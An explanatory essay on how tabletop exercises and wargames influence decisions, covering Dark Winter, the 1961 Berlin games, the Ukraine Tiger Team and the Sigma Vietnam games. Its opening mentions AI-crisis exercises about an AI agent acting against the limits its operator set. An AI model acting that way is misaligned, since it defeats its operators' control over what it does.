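# Tabletop exercises about AI crises: when they change decisions and when they are ignored

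## What is a tabletop exercise, and how can we tell that one changed a decision?

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which people talk through their response to an invented crisis, without moving real forces or touching real systems. Participants usually hold, or used to hold, jobs that would matter in a real crisis. Organisers give them news of the crisis over a few hours or days, and they decide what they would do. During the Cold War, officials used these exercises to rehearse wars over Berlin and Vietnam, and public health and emergency agencies use them to rehearse epidemics and chemical spills. Governments and laboratories (the companies that develop the most capable AI models) now do the same for AI crises, such as an AI agent that takes significant actions against the limits its operator set.

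Exercises cost money and take senior people away from their work, so it matters whether they change anything. Some officials have acted on what they learned in an exercise, while others have carried on as before after an unwelcome result. It is hard to tell which happened, partly because the people who run an exercise are often the ones who report on its success.

### Exercises, games and drills

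The standard American manual, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), divides exercises into those people talk through and those they act out. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents a scenario and gives the players a list of problems, with the understanding that nobody will hold a bad answer against them. The exercise normally produces proposed changes to plans, policies and procedures. In a drill, people carry out a single function for real, and evaluators measure the result against an established standard. For example, a hospital might time its staff as they put on protective suits.

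A wargame is a simulated conflict whose course depends on the decisions of human players bound by rules. *Do Wargames Impact Deterrence?* (Appleget, Kline and Wirtz, 2018) uses a definition by the analyst Peter Perla, in which no actual military forces take part and events both shape the opposing players' decisions and depend on them. PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023) sets out four ingredients used by Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution: human players, an immersive scenario, rules, and outcomes with consequences. A computer simulation of combat is not a wargame because it has no human players, and nor is a brainstorming session, because it has no rules.

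A political-military game is a wargame in which teams stand for governments and deal with diplomacy, public opinion and strategy as well as force. The best-known are the Pentagon's Sigma games of the 1960s on Vietnam. Schneider pointed out in an interview with the Hoover Institution that the games' own reports open with a warning that this is not a wargame in the usual sense. She also admitted that her academic definition did not fit the archive she was building, where organisers had used "simulation", "tabletop" and "exercise" for much the same thing.

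Whether the players' choices alter what happens next matters more than what an exercise is called. If the choices have no effect, the exercise can still expose a gap in a plan, but it cannot show a strategy failing against an opponent who adapts.

### Dark Winter, from request to report

Every exercise has a sponsor, the office or organisation that orders and pays for it. Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise at Andrews Air Force Base outside Washington on 22 and 23 June 2001, had several. A summary of the event, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, credits the idea to John Hamre of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Hamre wanted former senior officials to face a national security crisis that began with bioterrorism. The Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism, in Oklahoma City, provided the money. Tara O'Toole and Thomas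 Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University and Randy Larsen and Mark DeMier of ANSER, a research organisation, wrote the exercise and then ran it. In that second role they were the control team: the people who introduce events and decide what follows from the players' moves. (The Johns Hopkins centre files Dark Winter under tabletop exercises and, a few paragraphs down, calls it a "senior-level war game".)

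The players formed a mock National Security Council. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president. William Sessions, a former FBI director, played the FBI director, and Frank Keating, then governor of Oklahoma, played the state's governor. Five working journalists played the press, and about 60 observers watched.

The exercise consisted of three council meetings set over two weeks in a fictional December 2002. Control moved it along with injects, which are news or events that force players to make a decision. The script, the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), lists four kinds: briefings, memos to individual players, newspaper summaries and video news clips. The council had gathered to discuss Iraqi troops on the Kuwaiti border when the first clip reported a strange illness in Oklahoma City. Nunn then announced a confirmed case of smallpox. Inglesby, playing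 a special assistant, explained the disease, and O'Toole, playing the deputy health secretary, reported 20 confirmed and 30 suspected cases in three states. The country had 12 million doses of vaccine. Keating wanted to promise vaccination within 72 hours to all 3.5 million people in his state, which would have used more than a quarter of the national stock. A memo listed the questions to decide: who should get vaccine, whether to keep sending troops to the Gulf, and what to tell allies and the public.

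A control team then determines what the players' decisions lead to, a step called adjudication. It can use rules, calculation or its own judgement. In Dark Winter, experts modelled the epidemic with inputs that the Johns Hopkins centre describes as fictional. By the end, the epidemic had spread to 16,000 people in 25 states, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002). The control team in the Sigma games relied much more on judgement to decide how well the bombing worked and how the American public reacted.

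Players usually give their first impressions on the spot, in a discussion that officials in Washington call a "hot wash". The formal record is the after-action report, which describes what happened and what should change. For the Dark Winter exercise, *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) appeared in a medical journal in April 2002, a little over nine months after the event. Readers should look in such a report for findings, meaning specific faults or questions that the exercise revealed and that someone could act on. Dark Winter's five official conclusions vary in this respect. The conclusion that dealing with the media will be a major challenge is true, but it doesn't give anyone a specific action to take. The shortage of vaccine is a finding in the full sense, because a government can order more.

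The next step in the FEMA manual is an improvement plan, which lists each corrective action with a responsible party and a deadline. The organisations involved track every item until someone completes it. This process assumes that the sponsor has some authority over the people who must act. Dark Winter's sponsors were four nongovernmental organisations, which could try to persuade officials but could not buy vaccine themselves. Nunn took their case to a House hearing a month after the exercise.

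### The inner game and the outer game

The parts of the story so far that took place at the table belong to what Schneider calls the inner game. Her essay *What War Games Really Reveal* (2023) contrasts it with the outer game, which covers who convened the event, who played, how the organisers ran it and spread its results, and why they held it. In a Hoover Institution film about the archive, she extends the outer game to include a game's later influence on the world.

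An early twentieth-century example shows why the distinction is useful. Supporters of airpower in the US Army had aircraft included in the games at the Army War College, hoping to strengthen their case. The facilitators restricted what the aircraft could do, so airpower hardly affected the outcome, and opponents of investment gained new evidence for their side. The result had more to do with the rules and who wrote them than with the value of aircraft, but someone who saw only the inner game would have concluded that aircraft made little difference in war.

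The outer game of Dark Winter is also documented. According to Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine, the exercise was meant to shock influential people in Washington, and O'Toole told the magazine that it "succeeded magnificently". She and her colleagues were campaigners for biodefence, and they picked a disease for which the country was badly short of vaccine. That is a reason to be cautious about the size of their imaginary epidemic, but it doesn't affect the figure for the vaccine stock, which was real. The Johns Hopkins centre puts the stock at 7 to 12 million doses, so the figure in the script was, if anything, high. Schneider likewise treats questions about motive as context for a finding, not as grounds for dismissing it.

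### Four kinds of effect

People who say that an exercise "had an impact" may mean quite different things by it.

The most dramatic change is a reversal, in which a leader intended one thing, took part in an exercise or read its report, and then did another. The Sigma games would have been a clear example if the Johnson administration had given up gradual escalation in Vietnam after them. In the Hoover Institution podcast *Games People Play* (2024), Schneider judges that the games made almost no difference.

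Repairing a plan or procedure is a more modest result, and it is the one the FEMA manual mainly supports. The manual's example of a good corrective action is a seminar to clarify which city organisation does what after a hazardous material spill. Holding that seminar takes time and a budget, but nobody has to admit to a strategic error.

An exercise can also change what its participants believe, which may affect decisions years later. Between 1995 and 2000, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment ran 20XX, a series of games about future military technology, for promising civilians and officers who might shape policy for decades. One of them, Robert Work, became deputy secretary of defence in 2014, at least fourteen years after he played. He cited the games as an influence on his Third Offset Strategy, a push for investment in autonomy, unmanned systems and networks. No after-action report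 could have captured an effect that took so long to appear.

Finally, an exercise can make a decision already taken look well founded. In 2009 the Pentagon prepared a game to help settle how many troops to send to Afghanistan. Douglas Lute, President Obama's coordinator for the war, urged other agencies to stay away. He was sure the game would produce the number the Pentagon already wanted, and that the agencies' presence would give it "the legitimacy that it does not deserve", in words reported by the journalist Bob Woodward. Schneider sees something similar in a Taiwan game that Representative Mike Gallagher held for members of Congress in April 2023. Gallagher concluded from the game that the United States must "arm Taiwan to the teeth" while his committee was considering a large package of military aid to Taiwan. The players had discussed how to defend the island, but the organisers had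 not asked them whether to defend it.

Such an endorsement can have a substantial effect, since it may win votes or release funding, but it differs from changing the sponsor's mind. A single exercise can also confirm the sponsor's view and change another participant's mind.

### A test of influence

A claim that an exercise influenced a decision deserves belief when it meets four conditions:

1. The finding came before the decision.
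2. It reached someone with the power to take that decision.
3. Documents, or the testimony of people who were there, connect the two.
4. The decision went beyond what that person already intended.

We can't assume that the second condition is met. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, told the Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers* that it is unclear whether the Sigma recommendations ever reached the White House. The fourth condition matters most, because a troop-number game of the kind Lute described could come before the decision, reach the president's advisers and turn up in memoirs, and still have changed nothing.

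It is also the hardest to check. Schneider argues in the podcast that games tend to have influence when the people concerned have not yet formed an opinion. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* likewise warns that games held once stakeholders are fairly sure of their approach come too late to change decisions. But an official with no settled view is unlikely to have written one down, so the people most open to influence leave the poorest evidence of where they stood before. A strict test will therefore miss some real cases, and failing it shows only that influence is unproven.

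Dark Winter is a good case for this test because its organisers claim it had a large effect. According to Pitt Med, Vice President Dick Cheney asked for a briefing soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and O'Toole and others gave it that month. An order for new vaccine followed within the week. Larsen, in Recoil Offgrid's *Operation Dark Winter*, also recalls a request to brief the White House about nine days after the attacks. On this account, the finding reached the vice president and preceded the order. However, the testimony comes from the organisers, and the University of Pittsburgh had just hired O'Toole when its magazine, Pitt Med, published the story.

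The fourth condition is harder to establish. A slide that Inglesby showed the players lists an existing contract for 40 million doses, with first deliveries in 2004, and the Johns Hopkins summary confirms that the contract was real. So the government had already decided to rebuild its stock before the exercise at Andrews. The quantity later increased, reaching 300 million doses by the time of the Pitt Med article, and the pace may have changed too. The exercise may have contributed to that, but so may the September 11 attacks, which happened days before the briefing, and the anthrax letters that followed. A memo from August 2001 giving the intended size of the stockpile, together with a later one that cited the exercise, would largely settle the question. As things stand, Dark Winter presented a known problem to powerful people just when they were ready to pay for a solution, but the organisers'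 testimony doesn't show that it changed how much they bought.

### What the archives leave out

The best-known cases are a poor sample. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, said that the Naval War College had played the war with Japan in so many ways beforehand that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise. Appleget and colleagues note that the remark still gives the college's gaming "an enviable cachet", but they also find that armed forces sometimes miss the lessons of their own games. If officers play a war in enough ways, one version is bound to resemble what happens. Nimitz's remark is therefore good testimony that the games made officers familiar with the problem, but it does not link a particular finding to a particular decision. Hindsight also distorts the record of failures, because historians return to games that were right and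 ignored but have little reason to write about games that were wrong and ignored.

Secrecy also hides some games from researchers. The public archive described in the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative* holds only unclassified or declassified government games, and Schneider's team has been unable to find the 1963 Sigma game. Officials also choose what to release. In 2020 the Pentagon disclosed a game about Russian tactical nuclear weapons in which Mark Esper, the defence secretary, had played. Such disclosures are almost unheard of, and Schneider suspects that officials released this one to influence a fight over funding for an American weapon of the same type. She has found no sign that anyone briefed President Johnson on Sigma, but the records are too incomplete to show that nobody did.

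The reports have also become less informative. In the 1960s stenographers took down the players' words, so a reader can follow an argument and see who lost patience. Their records preserve General Curtis LeMay's notorious phrase about bombing the enemy "back into the Stone Age". Today's reports are mostly summaries. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that the stenographers went and that some of the candid remarks had embarrassed the people who made them. She does not blame classification for the change. Sponsors also influence the reports. The Naval War College now runs games mostly for large military organisations that want something from the result, and the report writers keep those readers in mind. The fourth condition is especially hard to apply to a polished summary, which rarely shows whether the players reached a conclusion during the game or the sponsor already held it. Even the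 Dark Winter script, which preserves the briefings and their slides, contains only what the control team gave the players. The players' comments and decisions went into separate summaries.

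## Do exercises held during a real crisis shape the response?

An exercise held during a real crisis is more likely than most to affect a decision, because officials have not settled what to do, they need an answer soon, and some of them take part in the exercise. But its influence is unusually hard to trace, since the same people spend those weeks reading intelligence, writing memos and bargaining with allies. American officials held such exercises over Berlin in September 1961 and over Ukraine in the winter of 2021–22.

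### From RAND to the Pentagon

The political-military game developed in the mid-1950s at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* draws on RAND's archives to trace how two RAND divisions built rival versions of a "Cold War Game". The mathematicians wanted to reduce international politics to quantities that game theory could handle. The social scientists thought this only hid the judgements inside the numbers, and built a more realistic game that left room for history, culture and psychology.

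Players of the mathematicians' game used nuclear weapons several times. In one session, the United States and the Soviet Union dropped hydrogen bombs in their early moves, and a third player, representing the Middle East, then occupied both. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the social scientists' game. W. P. Davison later wrote that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious in that game as the leaders they had criticised. The mathematicians never found a useful way to model human behaviour, and their game failed. The social scientists' game spread to universities and the State Department.

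The economist Thomas Schelling had spent time at RAND, where the organisers of war games decided in advance which weapons the players could use. He wanted players to discover the limits of a war during the game, as he thought the two sides had done while fighting in Korea. In 1960 he, Lincoln Bloomfield and Max Millikan worked out a simple format at MIT and Harvard, with a red team, a blue team and a control team, and tried it on a crisis in Iran. Schelling described it at a 1988 Harvard meeting, transcribed in Gould (2003), *Living in the Question?*. Players made their own decisions rather than impersonating particular officials. The members of a team had equal standing, apart from a chairman who helped them to agree. One of the first players was Walt Rostow, who joined the Kennedy White House the following year.

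Games like this took fairly little time to prepare and play. For three that RAND ran a little later, Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, estimated two to four weeks of work for three or four organisers, while the players spent only parts of a few days. In 1961 the Pentagon gained its own organisers, the Joint War Games Agency, which served the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But RAND prepared the Berlin games, under contract to Paul Nitze, the assistant secretary of defence for international security affairs. Nitze's list of proposed participants included one colonel from the joint war games staff.

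### A weekend at Camp David

In Schelling's account, the idea came up over dinner on 4 July 1961. A month earlier, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had met President Kennedy in Vienna and set an end-of-year deadline for a settlement on Berlin. Rostow and the dinner's host, the Pentagon official Charles Hitch, decided that somebody should run a game on Berlin like the MIT game on Iran. Schelling spent the summer at RAND preparing it with Alan Ferguson, another economist. East Germany closed the border in Berlin on 13 August, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume XIV, Berlin Crisis, 1961-1962*. If Schelling remembered correctly, the game had been in preparation for nearly six weeks when the Wall began to go up.

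The earliest record from the time is a secret memorandum by Nitze (1961), *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation*, written nine days after the border closed. Nitze feared that people inside or outside the government would misinterpret the exercise, so he gave it a cover title, "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning". He wanted to hold it over a long weekend outside Washington, and his office was asking the White House about Camp David, the president's retreat. His list of candidates included Rostow, Henry Kissinger, former secretary of state Dean Acheson, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and Bundy's aide Carl Kaysen.

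These invitations do not prove who attended. The Hoover Institution's archive summary, *Berlin Crisis Game, 1961* (1961), confirms that people from the White House, State and Defense played from 8 to 11 September, in two teams of about four. Later testimony places Kaysen, Kissinger, Pentagon official John McNaughton and Martin Hillenbrand, who ran German affairs at the State Department, in the games. Schelling recalled that most of the players ranked around deputy assistant secretary.

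The exercise had four moves. For each one, each team wrote down what it would do at once, what it expected the other side to do, and how it would respond. The control team combined the two papers, moved the clock forward by 12 to 48 hours, and added accidents or the actions of other countries. Each team then received its own version of the news, since Washington and Moscow would not have had the same intelligence. After the last move, the teams exchanged all their papers and could see how badly they had misread each other.

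The organisers found it surprisingly hard to start a fight. They had hoped to study how the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, would behave on the brink of nuclear war, but the players never came close to using it. Schelling said that if control had not kept inventing accidents and misunderstandings, everyone could have gone home at noon on Saturday. In an interview for WGBH's television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Kaysen said that he played Khrushchev and McNaughton played Kennedy. When an uprising broke out in East Berlin and West German police rushed to help the rebels, the two conspired to put it down and restore the previous position. Kaysen was unsure whether this revealed something about crises, about war games, or only about himself and McNaughton.

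A second game followed at Camp David from 29 September to 1 October, and a memorandum on it survives in the same archive. Gould's notes quote the journalist Fred Kaplan on the provocations Schelling devised across the two weekends. In one sequence, the blue team flew East German refugees out of Berlin and the red team shot down some of the aircraft. Dozens of people died and riots broke out, but the teams still held back.

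Schelling later attributed this to compromise within teams. When some members wanted a harsh step and others opposed it, they tended to agree to take it next time. The mild parts of the plan therefore took effect immediately while the harsh parts depended on a later trigger, so the other team saw only the mild parts. He also noticed that each team was far too confident that its signals were clear. Red misread blue even though the red players were Americans and often colleagues of the blue players.

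Some scholars at the 1988 meeting were unconvinced. David Welch asked whether having Americans play both sides had removed what made the real crisis dangerous, which was that Moscow and Washington saw it differently. Schelling answered a similar objection by saying that senior officials who played the Soviet side had revealed that they did not expect the Soviets to be as bold as their own speeches implied. Their choices in the game are still poor evidence about Khrushchev, though they are good evidence about American officials.

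In his memorandum, Nitze had ruled out from the start using such a game to predict outcomes or test policies, and he warned the players not to take the course of events too seriously. He expected the participants themselves to benefit most, so busy officials would gain little by sending someone else.

### What reached the people who decided

Kennedy's staff had been looking for an alternative to the existing Berlin plans for about three months before the Camp David exercise in September. Kaysen recalled that Kennedy came back from Vienna convinced that those plans were inadequate. If a fight over the city went badly, they called for attacking the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China with practically all American strategic weapons. Kennedy wanted the smallest response that would work.

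At least two papers from that search reached the top of the government, and both were written before the games. Schelling wrote "Nuclear Strategy in the Berlin Crisis" in early July. Bundy sent it to the president, and officials discussed its argument at a high-level meeting on 19 July. Kaysen's study of a limited nuclear strike went to General Maxwell Taylor, the president's military representative, on 5 September, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The first game began three days later. In a commentary on related papers, the Archive says Kaysen's report "undoubtedly" influenced the questions Kennedy then asked about the war plan, including whether a limited first strike was feasible. The evidence for that influence is a dated memorandum and the president's questions on the same subject.

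The evidence for the games is much weaker. In 1988 someone asked Schelling whether he had briefed anybody on their lessons. He had not, beyond the discussion that closed the weekend, though he thought players such as Hillenbrand might have briefed their own superiors. He also recalled that about a thousand copies of a paper of his circulated as a sort of "McNamara Bible", after the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. Gould identifies it in the notes as the published form of the July paper, so its argument cannot have come from a game played in September. Kaysen also misremembered the timing. He placed the Berlin game "much later" than the work on the limited strike, but the documents show they were days or at most weeks apart. Both men were speaking about 25 years after the event, so their accounts of cause and effect deserve some caution.

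The best surviving evidence linking the games to the response is that they involved some of the same people. In early autumn 1961 Nitze, his aide Colonel DeWitt Armstrong and Henry Rowen, another Pentagon official, began meeting British, French and West German representatives to agree on a series of responses to Soviet pressure. Armstrong and Rowen were both on the list for the first game. The allied plan had phases, and nobody wanted to discuss the fourth, which involved nuclear weapons. The weekends at Camp David probably had some influence on the Americans in those meetings. But this is an inference from who attended, and the search for graduated responses had begun before the games.

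In a separate interview for WGBH, Schelling described a game that tested a plan more directly. American, British, French and German players tried out a new agreement to treat a crisis in stages, with decisions fixed in advance for each stage. After two and a half days, they all agreed that the procedure had mainly shifted their arguments from what to do next to which stage they were in. Although the players came from the governments that would have used the plan, Schelling did not say that this finding led anyone to rewrite the procedure. He also learned from the games of those years that speed often mattered more than size. A platoon available within a day could do a job that would need a company if the response came later.

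Schneider goes further in the Hoover Institution's film about its archive, saying that players spoke of Camp David's influence and took its lessons straight to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Nitze could have carried them, since he advised Kennedy in both crises, as his biography *America's Cold Warrior* recounts. But in the film she names neither the players nor the decisions they affected. Schelling's recollection is, if anything, evidence against her claim. He said in 1988 that most of his circle had had no idea how frightened McNamara and others in Washington were over Cuba. The games' most striking result, that crises tend to calm down, had evidently not reassured those officials.

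The players were right in one respect. In late October 1961, Soviet and American tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the Wall, before both sides pulled back. As with Nimitz's remark about the war with Japan, this resemblance is not evidence that the game influenced what happened.

### Did the games lead to the hotline?

Accounts of wargaming often credit Schelling's games with leading to the hotline, the direct link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. This is plausible because teams at Camp David sent each other elaborate signals through military moves, and the signals were misunderstood. Officials who played may well have wanted a way to send a plain message.

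The Cuban missile crisis explains the hotline and its timing better than the games do. According to the Stanley Center (2020), people had suggested a direct link by 1958, two years before the MIT game, but they had got nowhere. The idea became attractive after poor communications made the Cuban crisis harder to manage and frightened both leaderships. The hotline also needed Soviet consent, and no Soviet official had played at Camp David. Schelling did not mention the hotline when the Harvard group asked what had come of the games. The games may have made a few Americans more receptive to the idea, but they cannot have been its origin.

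### Rehearsing the invasion of Ukraine

Sixty years later, the White House prepared for a Russian attack on Ukraine with a group it called the Tiger Team. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set it up in November 2021 and asked Alexander Bick, the National Security Council's director for strategic planning, to lead it. Bick brought in the departments of Defense, State, Energy, Treasury and Homeland Security and the government's aid agency, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Hot Air's *Inside the White House preparations for a Russian invasion* (2022). Bick has since written a chapter about the team, which Hoffman (2025), in *War in Ukraine*, reviewed for a military journal. Hoffman traces the team's creation to shortcomings in planning that came to light during the disorderly withdrawal from Kabul in the summer of 2021.

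The team held two tabletop exercises, each lasting several hours, and Cabinet officials took part in one. It also wrote a playbook of possible responses for the first two weeks of an invasion, according to the same Post report, excerpted in Political Wire's *White House Prepares Possible Response to Russia* (2022). The players in the Cabinet session thus outranked most of those at Camp David. Schelling had thought a Cabinet secretary was about the highest rank an organiser should invite. He said a president would be conscious that everyone was watching to see what he would do in a real crisis.

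Officials told the Post that the planning effort had helped them anticipate complications and had prompted them to act early, for instance by exposing Russian disinformation before Moscow could use it. This is the clearest effect in either case, because it is specific and people involved described it before anyone knew how the crisis would turn out. They were describing the planning as a whole, though, and the two exercises were a small part of it. Hoffman reports that the team used the exercises to explore its assumptions, but he does not name an assumption it dropped or a page of the playbook it rewrote as a result.

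Nitze hid his exercise behind a false name, but in February 2022 senior officials told a newspaper about theirs during a campaign to deter Russia and contest its version of events. They had reasons beyond informing the public, because disclosing that the Cabinet had rehearsed for the invasion sent a signal to Moscow and made the White House look good soon after the fall of Kabul.

It is harder to establish which parts of the playbook the government used once the war began. The Post's report appeared nine days before the invasion of 24 February, so it describes only preparations. Looking back, Bick credits the team with anticipating needs and with developing ideas that busy agency heads would have neglected. Hoffman finds him honest about the team's failures of imagination. A later Post article, excerpted on the Miller Center's *Alexander Bick* page, adds that Sullivan's tiger teams handled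 the release of secret intelligence and the logistics of getting weapons to Ukraine quickly. The deliveries continued after the invasion, so they are the most likely example of planning that the government used. But the article credits the teams and does not link the deliveries to an exercise.

Four days after the invasion, Sullivan formed another team to work through scenarios in which Russia used tactical nuclear weapons or attacked supply convoys in NATO countries, as the New York Times reported and 19FortyFive's *Why Biden's "Tiger Team" Is Wise to Prepare for Russian Attacks* recounts. He had also commissioned the first team, so his decision to repeat the method is modest evidence that he found it useful.

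The playbook covered only two weeks, a serious limitation in a war that went on for years. In the same book as Bick's chapter, the scholar Kori Schake criticises the administration for refusing Ukraine's requests for advanced weapons, then agreeing months or even years after the weapons would have helped most. The administration was cautious because it feared escalation. Rehearsing the first two weeks could speed up deliveries that everyone already supported, but it could not settle how much risk the president was willing to take.

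American readiness has other explanations. The columnist David Ignatius, quoted in Political Wire's *Secret Planning Kept White House a Step Ahead of Russia* (2022), gives much of the credit for the coalition behind Ukraine to a year of private diplomacy by the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, and other officials. Intelligence also mattered. Sullivan says in the Taipei Times (2026) account of the period that the evidence shown to European allies was overwhelming, but that they disbelieved it because an invasion made no sense to them. Washington and these allies therefore disagreed about the threat before the American exercises began, and the Americans held the exercises because they already took the invasion seriously. A joint exercise might have helped the sceptics, since players have to accept the premise for an afternoon, but that is a guess.

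### Preparation without an exercise

Both governments were still deciding what to do when the exercises took place. Many of the players would have had to carry out the response themselves, and their colleagues were already drafting a plan with gaps to fill. An exercise plausibly has more effect in such conditions. If the person who learns a lesson is also writing the plan, nobody else has to relay it, which is close to Nitze's reason for telling officials to come in person.

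But the same conditions would have produced well-prepared officials even without an exercise. Kaysen knew the Berlin problem thoroughly before he played Khrushchev, and Bick's team worked on Ukraine full time. To measure what the exercises added, one would want to compare these two cases with a similar crisis in which a similar team wrote a plan but never rehearsed it, and they include no such comparison. Both cases are American, and most of what we know about the exercises comes from people who ran them, played in them or worked for the administration that held them. The shared conditions also aren't enough by themselves to make an exercise shape the response, because senior officials played the Sigma games while Washington was still choosing its course in Vietnam.

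## Why did the Sigma war games not change American policy in Vietnam?

In 1964, senior American officials simulated the bombing of North Vietnam in two Sigma war games, and the bombing failed in both. Sustained bombing began anyway in March 1965. The games had little effect mainly because President Johnson's administration had already ruled out giving up South Vietnam, and the players had no better plan for saving it. Officials also had reasons to doubt the games, some of them reasonable at the time.

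The Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency ran the Sigma series from 1962 to 1967. Jacob Ganz, who manages the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme, counts ten games in the institution's panel discussion *To War or Not to War* (2024). The first, in February 1962, began with a crisis in Laos and spread to Vietnam. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) quotes the red team explaining its strategy, "our objective was to win even though it might take years". The red team thought the blue team, which played the American side, wanted only to avoid losing. The lesson was that American troops sent into such a war "will be there for some time".

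The agency probably cancelled the missing game of 1963, which was to have been about Indonesia and Malaysia, before anyone played. It reported the cancellation in a bulletin in 1966.

### The case for bombing the North

By early 1964 the American-backed government in Saigon was losing ground to the Viet Cong, the Communist guerrillas in the South. North Vietnam directed and supplied them. Walt Rostow, who had played in the first MIT game and now ran policy planning at the State Department, thought that bombing the North could save the Saigon government. He believed that the North's leaders would call off the war to protect the industry they had built and to avoid becoming dependent on China. The bombing could start small and grow, so that they would give in mainly out of fear of heavier bombing to come.

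A group of officials from several agencies, led by Robert Johnson of the State Department, examined this theory and reported on 1 March that it probably would not work. On 17 March the president nonetheless made an independent, non-Communist South Vietnam a formal aim of American policy in a directive, NSAM 288. He also ordered preparations so that gradual bombing could start at 30 days' notice, but he did not order the bombing itself.

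### Sigma I-64: four days in April

The agency held Sigma I-64 from 6 to 9 April, three weeks after the directive. According to the archive's summary of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, the game was meant to test the American strategies proposed for an escalating war in Vietnam. Three teams of about 15 people each represented the United States and South Vietnam (blue), North Vietnam and the Viet Cong (red), and China (yellow).

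Schneider told the Hoover Institution that the 1964 games had two levels of players. An action group of colonels, brigadier generals and senior civilians, who had time for the details, did the daily work and recommended a policy to a smaller group of principals. The principals met less often and made the choice. In the April game, they included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and General Maxwell Taylor, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

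The teams sent the control team messages listing their military and political actions. Adjudication was "free", meaning that control used its own judgement to decide whether the bombing weakened Hanoi's will. In one event that control introduced, dated 22 July 1964, the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh flew to New York and addressed United Nations delegates in fluent English. He showed them photographs, some of them faked, of civilians killed by American bombs.

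Blue raised the pressure on the North step by step, and red responded by sending more troops into the South, where the government's already bad position worsened. After two moves, blue could either greatly expand the war and risk a massive Chinese intervention, as in Korea, or back down and lose prestige. The final report added that such a campaign would need strong support from Congress and the public.

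Schneider and Ganz quote the game's director as writing that North Vietnam could probably "absorb any quantity of punishment" and still keep up the pressure. But the director was referring only to the air attacks and commando raids that South Vietnam's own forces could then carry out, so the quote is weaker evidence about American bombing than it looks.

### Sigma II-64: the principals return

In August, after clashes between American destroyers and North Vietnamese patrol boats in the Gulf of Tonkin, American aircraft bombed the North's coast and Congress passed a resolution supporting the use of force. The agency ran a second game in September. Historians often describe it as a direct test of Rostow's theory, though Schneider told the Hoover Institution panel she was not sure it was.

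This time the best-known players were the principals: General Earle Wheeler, who had succeeded Taylor as chairman, Air Force chief of staff Curtis LeMay, deputy defence secretary Cyrus Vance, and Bundy again. According to the archive's description of *SIGMA II-64 Memorandum from W.Y. Smith to Bundy*, Bundy approved his own participation. The organisers dropped the Chinese team. John McNaughton, who handled Vietnam for defence secretary Robert McNamara, played on the red side, and Schneider believes he had done so in April too.

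In the game's scenario, which ran into the spring of 1965, the player acting as president sent a Marine force to South Vietnam on 26 February. After air strikes on 2 April, control reported no sign that Hanoi was halting its offensive. Viet Cong attacks increased immediately, and the Communists in neighbouring Laos also became active. The final report called this sort of tit-for-tat escalation a "nibbling" strategy. The game ended in stalemate.

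Robert Myers, one of the CIA's players, stated the conclusion most bluntly in a memorandum of 1 October. He wrote that bombing would have only a limited effect and that up to five American divisions would not materially change the situation. If the government was also unwilling to use nuclear weapons, he saw "a grave question of how the US is supposed to win". Bombing and ground troops were the two main instruments that the administration would soon use.

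Once the real war had grown, the organisers used the games to ask how to end it. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* covers a week of play in July 1965 by officers from lieutenant colonel to major general and civilians of similar rank. The agency made a video summary, showed it to senior officials and recorded their discussion. The game of September 1966 started from the unlikely premise that a hungry and weakened North had agreed to scale down the fighting, and it ended with 100,000 Viet Cong still in the South. The Blue team and control were still arguing about what bombing could achieve. The agency made another film, but the *SIGMA I-66 Game Documentation* describes it as available for "selective presentation on request", so officials could avoid the results by not asking to see it.

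### Who heard about the results

Schneider and Ganz write that the final reports reached the desks of cabinet officials, and that State Department and National Security Council officials drew on the games in their deliberations. They have found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to President Johnson.

The White House may still have known about the games. The Johnson presidential library holds the Joint War Games Agency's 201-page *Sigma I-64 final report* in the National Security File, so a copy probably reached the president's national security staff. Bundy, who ran that staff, had played in both games and saw Johnson constantly. Johnson also made many of his decisions over Tuesday lunches with a few advisers, where somebody could have mentioned Sigma without it being recorded. The lack of evidence does suggest that nobody gave the president the kind of formal briefing that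 would have produced a memorandum.

One witness, Robert Johnson, believed that President Johnson had "probably" read the results, according to *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985). But the article treats Robert Johnson's study group and the war game as parts of one project, so it is unclear whether he meant the group's results or the game's.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, made the clearest use of Sigma. His *Letter From the Under Secretary of State (Ball)*, sent to Secretary of State Dean Rusk on 31 May 1964, listed awkward questions for a conference on Vietnam about to open in Honolulu. In the fifth, he asked why the government was considering air attacks when a recent war game had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". He had already put this to colleagues, who replied that the players had handled the game crudely and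 that its 60 days of action were too few. Ball accepted that these answers had some force, but he complained that the planners had not applied the game's lessons to the plans they were now proposing.

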